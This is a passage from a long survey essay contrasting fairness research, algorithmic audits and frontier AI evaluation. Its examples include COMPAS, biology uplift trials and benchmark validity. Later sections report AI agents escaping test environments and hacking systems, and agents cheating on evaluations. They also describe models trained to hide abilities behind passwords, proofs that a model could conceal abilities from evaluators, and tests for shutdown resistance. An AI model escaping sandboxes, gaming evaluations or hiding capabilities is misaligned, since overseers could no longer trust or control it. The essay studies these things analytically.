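The theorem shows that Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance while keeping predictive parity, but this does not clear COMPAS, because a county may decide that predictive parity is the wrong condition to keep. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one condition over another, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept that statistics alone cannot define. She calculated that if the tool kept predictive parity and also equalised false positive rates, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Letting PPV differ a little between the groups makes the error rates much easier to balance, and she thinks this may sometimes be the better course.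 But the same label would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for each group, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race.

The harm also depends on how a court uses the score. Suppose the court added a year to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk score. By Chouldechova's formula, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants. If a high score brought help with housing or treatment instead, people with false positives would benefit.

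The base rates are also open to dispute. ProPublica and Northpointe counted arrests, but the tool is supposed to predict crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the measured gap in base rates will be larger or smaller than the true gap, and any fairness measure that uses those rates may be misleading. Choosing a different fairness criterion doesn't settle whether arrests are a good measure of crime, which is a question of construct validity.

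### Whether to use the system at all

Chouldechova ended her paper by defending risk scores. She cited research in which statistical tools tended to be more accurate than professional judgement, and warned against abandoning them because of "negative headlines". Many fairness researchers would agree that the task is to find and reduce the bias. Auditors more often ask whether anyone should use the system, whether it works, and what a person can do about a wrong result.

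COMPAS does not do especially well on those questions. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the tool ranked their risk correctly 63.6% of the time. Northpointe's study had found 68%, still below the 70% that the company describes as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. A comparison between groups can miss this kind of weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if two groups have equal base rates, giving everybody the same score meets all three of their fairness conditions, although it is useless for telling people apart. The high-risk label also overstated women's risk compared with men's, since 47.5% of the women given it reoffended, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

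Defendants also had little chance of contesting a score. ProPublica reported that Northpointe based it on 137 questions and kept the calculation secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public data to infer parts of the formula and concluded that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, which could lead to someone spending extra years in prison. Its results also contradict some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains. Secrecy made it harder for defendants to find errors and for critics to assess the tool accurately.

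A purely mathematical study of fairness may not qualify as an audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) require an audit to have a specific target and to be intended, at least implicitly, to hold someone to account. When they collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, they left out papers that examined fairness in the abstract or tested a hypothetical model the researchers had trained themselves.

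The best-known criticism of such abstraction came from within fairness research. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, presented it at the field's own conference. Programmers manage complexity by hiding whatever a given piece of code doesn't need to know. Selbst and colleagues argued that this habit makes technical fixes for unfairness "ineffective, inaccurate" and sometimes dangerous, because the details it hides are often the social ones. They described five "traps", which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) summarise:

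- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system in which fairness has to hold, such as the judge who reads the score.
- The portability trap is to move a solution from one social setting to another where it may mislead or do harm.
- The formalism trap is to treat an equation as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on context, on procedure and on people's ability to contest a decision.
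- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a technology changes the institution that adopts it.
- The solutionism trap is to forget that the best answer may involve no technology.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) finds the framing trap in studies of how much accuracy a model must lose to become fairer. That framing makes fairness look like something that has to be justified, while taking the value of accuracy for granted. The criticism applies less well to Chouldechova, who did follow the scores through to sentences, although under hypothetical sentencing rules. The traps are also more useful as warnings than as a method, because every measurement leaves something out and the list does not show which omissions are acceptable.

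Raji and colleagues, one of whom worked at the ACLU, went further and argued that people on all sides of the debate wrongly assume that deployed systems work. For example, a method that makes a model's decisions fairer while keeping its ranking of candidates makes sense only if the ranking was right. They observed that auditors of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether the tool can pick good employees. Under that rule, the ratio between groups' selection rates should be at least 80%. New York City's law also uses this ratio.

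Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported failures by cause. Some systems attempt impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others have engineering faults, break down in conditions their designers didn't foresee, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. In one British case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for students who had sent someone else to take an English exam. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, few of them by disproving the charge of cheating.

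Idaho built a formula to set limits on assistance for people with disabilities after discarding two-thirds of its historical records because of errors. Staff who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. Raji and colleagues consider a missing appeals process a safety defect in the system itself, like the lack of a failsafe on a smoke alarm. An equal error rate would have done little for people in Idaho who could not get a wrong allowance corrected.

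These cases show that failures happen and can ruin people, but not how common failures are, because Raji and colleagues chose the cases from a database of incidents and controversies. They also called fears that humans would lose control of AI extremely premature, because those fears depend on systems being able to carry out any goal they are given. This part of their 2022 argument has dated, since general-purpose models have become far more capable. Their point about benefits offices and hiring software has held up better, because a powerful model can still be the wrong tool for a particular decision.

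### Why fairness researchers still want a number

Fairness researchers can reply that nobody can check a claim of harm until somebody defines the harm. Corvi, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that with a vague definition, people cannot tell what a measurement means or what a proposed remedy is supposed to fix. A precise definition helps separate disagreement over what counts as harm from disagreement over how to measure it, which critics often confuse. The COMPAS dispute supports their argument. Because ProPublica defined its error rates and released its data, rather than making only a general accusation of racism, opponents could rerun the analysis, statisticians could find the equation behind the disagreement, and Barenstein could find a problem in the data three years later.

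*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) describes a tension between measures that are sensitive to people's different social circumstances and measures that meet a standard of publicity, which roughly means that everyone can see how they apply. A false positive rate is precise and easy to make public, but it doesn't show whether a defendant lost a job while in custody.

Rismani and colleagues reviewed measures from peer-reviewed computing papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. They borrow from safety engineering the distinction between a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, and the harm itself. An unequal error rate is a hazard that can lead to the harm of extra months in jail. In their review, 87.5% of fairness measures assessed the model or its output. They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. Only 27%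 of all the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The review leaves out work by newsrooms and civil rights groups, but for the papers it covers, it suggests that fairness researchers have made their claims checkable and have not often checked whether the numbers correspond to what happens to people.

### Affected people as experts on harm

To decide which harms to measure, auditors often consult the people a system affects. Birhane and colleagues call this stage of an audit "harms discovery". They cite a study of child-welfare algorithms in which researchers held workshops with frontline workers and families. Auditors consult people who live with a system because they know what its mistakes lead to and may notice errors that outsiders miss.

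In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) tried this with teachers in Hawaiʻi, where the state requires public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a Hawaiian-language immersion programme. All but one had used AI tools, and 15 had used them for teaching. After a short presentation on generative AI and its biases, the teachers discussed their own experiences and looked at real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. These included a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures of a modern Hawaiian classroom and a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. The teachers then sketched tools that would help them catch bad outputs.

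They raised five kinds of misrepresentation: factual errors, superficial treatment of the culture, Western accounts of history, a lack of diversity, and the portrayal of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. When one teacher asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year, it mixed up two tales about the demigod Māui. Others objected to the pineapples in the pictures, which they associated with plantations and colonisation, and would have preferred taro. The classroom shown reminded one group of the 1980s. Teachers also complained that everyone in the pictures looked Polynesian, when their own schools were far more mixed. A test that counted only how often Hawaiians appear might have given those pictures a good score.

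The tools they designed also differed from standard ones. An ordinary fact-checker compares a statement with a reference text, but some teachers explained that traditional stories and proverbs have several legitimate interpretations. They wanted to know who wrote a source, who taught the writer, and who taught that teacher. Zhao and colleagues had planned to build a general-purpose auditing tool, but gave up the idea after hearing this.

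Zhao and colleagues did not run standard tests on the same outputs, so the study does not prove that such tests would have missed all these problems. A good factual test might have caught the muddled stories. The presentation on bias and the choice of flawed examples may also have shaped what the teachers noticed, although half of them said they had already come across bias in AI tools. The 22 teachers were volunteers, all from elementary schools on one island, and the workshops included no students or outside cultural practitioners. The three researchers who analysed the transcripts were cultural outsiders, though two of the nine team members are Native Hawaiian.

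Local knowledge also varied within the group. Some teachers in one workshop saw nothing biased in the pineapple puzzle, and teachers in that workshop had never heard of the bamboo stamp. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to people with closer ties to the culture, and recording disagreements instead of averaging them out. Even the best-informed participant can judge only the outputs she sees. Similarly, no defendant in Broward County could have learned from his own score that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Finding that disparity required applying a defined measure to thousands of records.

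The teachers showed little interest in persuading AI companies to improve their models. They mostly wanted help with their own decisions, such as whether a lesson plan was fit to use or whether to use AI at all. They disagreed about who should run an auditing tool built for them. Teachers in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school.

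## Harm as a catastrophe to be prevented

Frontier evaluators mostly use "harm" for a severe event that has not yet happened and may have no precedent. They have no victims to interview and no court records to match, so they must judge the danger from other evidence. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines such events by their scale. They include damage that is very large even relative to how widely people use the system, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, and severe disruption of the social or political order, such as a war between states. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy set a similar threshold, according to a summary in *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. The policy counted only devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened otherwise, which would exclude an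 attack by a terrorist who could have learned as much from a textbook.

These definitions leave out Michigan's false fraud accusations and the unequal error rates in Broward County. Shevlane and colleagues set aside harm from models that do important work incompetently, because ordinary tests of accuracy already address it. They also set aside harm that depends mostly on wider social and economic forces. Frontier evaluators worry less about systems that do damage by working badly, as Michigan's did, than about models that work well, either for a malicious user or in pursuit of a goal nobody gave them.

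### What the tests look for

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities that a person or an AI might need to cause a catastrophe, so that testers could look for them while a model is still in the laboratory. They include exploiting flaws in software, deceiving people, helping someone acquire weapons, building new AI systems, and spreading copies of itself beyond the developer's control. Google DeepMind was already testing for manipulation with a game called Make-me-say, in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

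An ability does no damage until someone or something uses it, so evaluators also test a model's tendencies. For example, they check whether it resists being shut down or pursues long-term goals that no user or developer supplied. Shevlane and colleagues expected these tests to be harder to build than tests of ability. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

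They therefore proposed a cautious rule that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own aims turn out to be wrong. A model without those abilities would count as safe enough whatever its tendencies, which is why capability tests became so important. The tests would start with smaller models before a large training run, continue during training and resume before and after release. A bad enough result would be a reason to delay or stop the work.

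### Thresholds that call for safeguards

Companies turned this into policy by naming levels of capability in advance and attaching safeguards to each. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes its commitments as "if-then". If a model could help create dangerous weapons, for instance, the company must have stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated such safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

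The thresholds proved much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies or governments to act.

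The policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic offered this as one justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026, when it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

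One threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, a decision it based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document dated the day before, the company's newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He finds the two statements compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. An auditor would be unlikely to issue a finding about a product that has not been built. It makes sense for a frontier evaluator to do so, because the threshold is meant to give people time to prepare and is of little use if the company declares it met only after the danger has arrived.

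### The case for testing before release

The reasoning behind these policies can be set out in four steps:

1. Some harms cannot be undone.
2. It is therefore unacceptable to wait for victims before acting.
3. What a model can do is a usable early sign of such harm.
4. Developers should therefore test models before anyone uses them.

Irreversibility doesn't distinguish catastrophes from other harms. A defendant jailed because of a wrong score can't get those months back, while some events that meet the definition of a catastrophe, such as a very large financial loss, are at least partly reversible. The worst cases are different because society may have no chance to learn from the first one. A state can correct a benefits system after the first thousand complaints, but a new pathogen may spread across the world before anyone identifies it.

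A release can be irreversible too. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of its researchers points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them for anyone to download. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

Whether waiting is acceptable depends on how likely the event is and how much prevention costs. Suppose an event would kill 50,000 people. If its probability is one in 1,000 each year, it would kill an average of 50 people a year. If the probability is one in a million, the average is one death every 20 years. Governments have no method for determining which figure is closer to the truth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early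 may lock in measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Cheap precautions are easy to justify under this uncertainty, and testing is cheap compared with stopping development. The METR essay adds that safeguards take time to build. A company that starts only when a study finds serious danger may have nothing ready for months.

### Why counting does not carry over

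Fairness researchers and auditors can often measure a harm by counting how often it happens. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the difference between two groups' error rates to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. When both rates are near one half, the margin of error with n cases in each group is 1.96 × √(0.5/n), which equals 0.03 when n ≈ 2,134. ProPublica had roughly that many cases, so its estimate of the gap in false positive rates, about 21 points, was accurate to within about 3 points.

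The same number of tests provides much weaker evidence about a rare disaster. Suppose evaluators run 2,134 tests on a model and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so the evaluators can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.14%. That would still allow about 1,400 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

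A dangerous model could easily pass. If it failed once in 10,000 uses, 2,134 tests would miss the problem about 81% of the time, and a million uses would then produce around 100 failures. This calculation understates the risk because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, whereas malicious users search deliberately for a request that works. Evaluators also cannot count catastrophes in a laboratory, so they count substitutes, such as dangerous answers, and then have to argue about what those answers would lead to.

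Evaluators can make the problem more manageable in two ways. The first is to concentrate on situations where failure is likely, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, for example by giving a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. This finds faults faster, but the failure rate in such tests no longer estimates the rate in ordinary use. The second is to test what a model is able to do, which usually does not require detecting rare events. If a model can solve a problem half the time, a few dozen attempts will reveal it, and one success proves that it is possible. Capability tests are therefore much easier statistically, but evaluators must then show that the ability would lead to harm outside the test.

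### From test scores to the laboratory bench

Biology provides the best evidence on that last step. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Biosecurity researchers feared that such a model could guide a beginner through work that once required years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do so in a real laboratory.

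The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI companies, was one of the funders and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

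The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

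The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement, but they make a much larger effect unlikely.

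AI helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better working alone. An evaluator who saw only these results would expect AI to help novices at the bench much more than Hong and colleagues found it did.

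One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text cannot convey. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the trial's transcripts and notebooks for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and found another. In the DNA task, the original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many had also requested wrong fragments, and according to their notebooks, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, although the 29 may also have been the more able participants.

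Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the failure to wrong advice, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much the models of December 2026 would help a novice, and only a new trial could show whether better advice now leads to more finished work. Participants also had an easier task than a real attacker, who would first have to obtain a laboratory and materials. The trial is still useful as a baseline because it established how beginners perform without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

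Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into disasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the forecasters had overestimated how many participants would succeed in the 2025 trial. Capability is a usable early sign of where to look for risk, but a poor measure of how large the risk is.

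### Whether the tests can come first

The tests that best predict harm are also the slowest. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still informative. The shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than cost. This one cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute has commissioned a similar trial for hacking, with 157 participants, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

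A trial every six months can guide safeguards on a model that its developer can still change, but it comes too late for weights that are already public. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody has yet learned to draw out. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its results. Shevlane and colleagues cited this as an example of why evaluation is necessary but insufficient, and warned that too much trust in evaluation could lead companies to release dangerous models. Despite these problems, there is still a case for testing first, but passing the tests doesn't establish that a model is safe.

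### Danger that lies outside the model

In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that evaluators are looking for danger in the wrong place, because whether an output does harm usually depends on its context. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, since the malicious part is the link or attachment, which the user may never show it. Refusing all such requests would mainly hurt honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put much of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters.

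Fairness researchers made a similar complaint about the framing trap, in which a study leaves out the judge who reads the score. The laboratory trial also supports the objection, since the same answer is much less useful to someone without equipment or practice. *ANCHOR* cites research finding that 11 of 32 AI systems can already copy themselves. No catastrophe has followed, so a catastrophe must depend on other conditions too.

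Frontier evaluators accept much of this. In the Apollo Research paper *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish what a system could do under any circumstances from what it can do with the resources it has now. A model that knows how to browse the web can't do so without an internet connection. They call such resources "affordances" and recommend an audit whenever a company proposes to expand them, such as by releasing a model more widely or connecting it to new tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise writes that whether someone can misuse a system to build a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

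Frontier AI evaluators still have good reasons to test the model itself. A general-purpose model ends up in many settings that its developer never examined, and if somebody steals or publishes the weights, the developer loses control of the setting. The email example works because persuasive writing is common and mostly harmless. Expert help with a dangerous virus is rare, and far fewer people have an innocent need for it, so a defender gains more by restricting it at the source. The objection is even weaker for an agent that can act on its own, because the model supplies some of the conditions for harm that a human user would otherwise provide.

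### Present victims and possible ones

Critics also object that speculative disasters take attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Regulators have limited staff, so work on imagined pandemics leaves less time for wrongful fraud accusations. Critics also argue that someone with a documented injury has a stronger moral claim to help than someone who may never be injured. They suspect that claims about the future are convenient for companies because nobody can prove them wrong.

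The concern about attention has some basis. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise from the most capable models. They reasoned that uncertainty about these risks is high and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, would cover the broader concerns. Dividing the work this way is sensible if those bodies receive comparable money and influence, but otherwise the people affected by the broader concerns lose out.

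Defenders of frontier evaluation reply that an injury is no less serious for happening in the future. This rebuts the view that only present harm counts, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget, which depends partly on probabilities that nobody can measure. The two kinds of work also don't always compete. The skills needed to test for a dangerous virus are of little use in auditing a benefits office, so cancelling one project would not automatically staff the other.

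Events in 2026 made it harder to dismiss catastrophic harm as speculation. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts for uses that could support such weapons. This is evidence that some people may be trying to develop them, but not that they would have succeeded. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Such events became widely known through an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics can no longer dismiss loss of control because systems are too unreliable to pursue a goal, as Raji and colleagues did in 2022, but they can still question whether an AI that can break into a system could also kill thousands of people, which is a much larger step.

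These incidents also left logs and identifiable victims, so outsiders can investigate them much as auditors investigate a faulty benefits system. And they showed that testing before release is itself risky, since the agents escaped from tests. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model could spread might end with the model spreading. They recommended isolating risky models and tightly controlling their network access. A developer has to do this before the first test, when it knows least about what the model can do.

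## What a test result shows about a system

Suppose a developer sends a new model 500 harmful requests, such as questions about how to grow a dangerous virus or track a former partner's phone. The model refuses all of them, and the developer announces a perfect safety score. Fairness researchers, auditors and frontier evaluators would each dispute that claim on different grounds, because they have different standards for claiming to understand a system.

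### Construct validity

A fairness researcher would ask what the developer means by "safety" and whether refusals measure it. Social scientists face this kind of question whenever they measure a construct, which is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They choose something they can observe, such as income for social class, and make assumptions about how the two are related. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers capture the construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) proposed that computer scientists adopt social scientists' methods, and argued that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured.

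Their clearest example comes from American health care, where statistical models select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The aim is to find the patients with the greatest needs, but need is hard to observe, so many of the models predict the cost of a patient's future care instead. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. In one model that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A programmer could confirm that such a model predicts costs accurately without noticing the error of treating cost as need. COMPAS has the same weakness, since it counts arrests in place of crimes.

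Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to look for such mismatches. One is to repeat the measurement. A statistical model of teachers' effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though few teachers change that much in a year. Researchers can also check whether a measure covers the whole construct, agrees with other trusted measures of it, and predicts outcomes that the construct should affect. They should also consider what happens once people start using the numbers. No single check is decisive, and validity is always a matter of degree.

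*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, a 2025 position paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues, extended the argument to systems that generate text and images. They separate four things that evaluators often treat as one: the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the measurements. If the idea is text that demeans social groups, the definition might list the groups and the patterns of language that count, such as comparing people to animals. The instruments would include instructions for the people who label the text, and the measurements would be the counts from their labels.

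Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a concept to a way of measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. Two popular benchmarks for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they could disagree. Writing the definition down separately also lets people who cannot read code dispute it. For example, disabled people might point out that it leaves out calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues concede that adopting their framework would take a lot of work. They make a good case that it would expose hidden choices, but they do not test whether evaluations built this way are better at predicting harm.

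A large review found that the faults they describe are widespread in the field. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Most of the 445 papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers gave estimates of uncertainty or ran statistical tests, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

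Reused questions were another common problem. More than a third of the benchmarks took material from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training. Exam questions can give misleading results even if a model has not seen them. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

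The review has two limits. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The UK's AI Security Institute was one of the institutions that produced it, so interest in construct validity is no longer confined to fairness researchers.

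The 500 refusals raise similar doubts, starting with whether the requests were harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined studies that count how often attackers get a model to comply with harmful requests. One study used 160 prompts meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but some merely asked for advice on dating apps or how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues assessed whether answering the ten prompts about political activities would violate OpenAI's policy: one clearly would, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that refused even the acceptable prompts would score better despite being less useful. A model that refused every request, including a nurse's question about overdoses, would also score better.

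The scoring can also be wrong. A person or another model has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and the rate they report depends on their mistakes:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In an example from the paper, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so one model's measured rate is 60% and the other's is 46%. If the judge flags nothing, the measured rate is zero whatever the model does. A program that only looks for stock refusal phrases could come close to this if a model apologised and then answered anyway.

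If the judge was reliable, a fairness researcher would therefore accept that the model refused these 500 requests, but not that it is safe, or that it is safer than a rival that refused 480 from a different list.

### Evidence of what happens to people

Auditors want to know how a system affects people where it is in use, and they want evidence strong enough to force a company, court or regulator to respond. Jacobs and Wallach recount how Human Rights Watch found such evidence about Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system measured each claimant's monthly income over a period that began when the person applied. If an employer paid a claimant £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could count both as one month's wages and deny the claimant money on the assumption that they earned £2,000 a month. The investigators identified the rule and showed how it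 hurt people, so it was clear what the government needed to fix.

The system's developers could have found this fault before anyone complained by checking whether a claimant's measured income changed with the starting date. Auditors and fairness researchers can therefore make the same discovery. But a fairness researcher may be satisfied once she has explained the error, while an auditor still has to get somebody to correct it.

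Evidence strong enough to force a change does not always show which change to make. A hospital might respond to the 18% figure by reserving places for Black patients, but the model would still use cost as a measure of need and could still miss the sickest people within each group. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the disparity to this use of cost, which was a more useful finding.

An auditor would learn very little from the 500 refusals, because nobody in the test was a real user. The developer may have tested the model alone, while the public uses an app that adds its own instructions, a search tool and a memory of past conversations. The auditor would prefer to test that app, or to collect conversations from people who use it, as The Markup did with its panel of Facebook and YouTube users. She would also look for people the model had wrongly refused to help. If the developer advertised that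 its product refuses all harmful requests, no number of laboratory refusals could prove the claim, but one documented case of the product helping a stalker would disprove it. However, the auditor might find that case only after the stalker had used the advice.

### An upper limit on ability

A frontier evaluator would want to know what the model could do if it did not refuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who steals the weights can undo this with further training. Before a release, the most useful finding would be an upper limit on the model's ability, for example that even a skilled attacker could not get it to design a working virus.

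To find that limit, evaluators have to draw out the best performance they can, a process they call elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that people can improve a finished model in many ways, from careful prompts to external tools. An evaluator who skips these steps may underestimate what others will later achieve. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says testers should match their effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. That paper gave the company 75% on this point, partly because the framework did not state what those resources were.

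Evaluators can also test elicitation itself. *The Elicitation Game* tested various techniques on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could tell when a technique had missed it. It is less clear how well the results carry over to abilities that nobody planted.

Elicitation can fail even when a model isn't hiding any ability. Evaluators often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of people doing the task well. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do better with strategies no human would use, so teaching it to imitate people could understate what it can do.

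Passing a test normally shows that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the evaluator did not try hard enough to elicit it. Tests therefore establish the least a model can do much more easily than the most it can do. Even passes need checking, because METR found that the AI agent had cheated or hacked the evaluation in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

The problem is worse if the model might be concealing what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, as long as it can detect every difference between situations that its evaluator can detect. Trying harder to elicit the ability does not help, although an evaluator that can detect more differences might expose it. A company that infers from behaviour alone that its model lacks a dangerous ability must therefore assume that the model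 is not hiding it. The theorem shows that such concealment is possible, but it does not show that current models do it.

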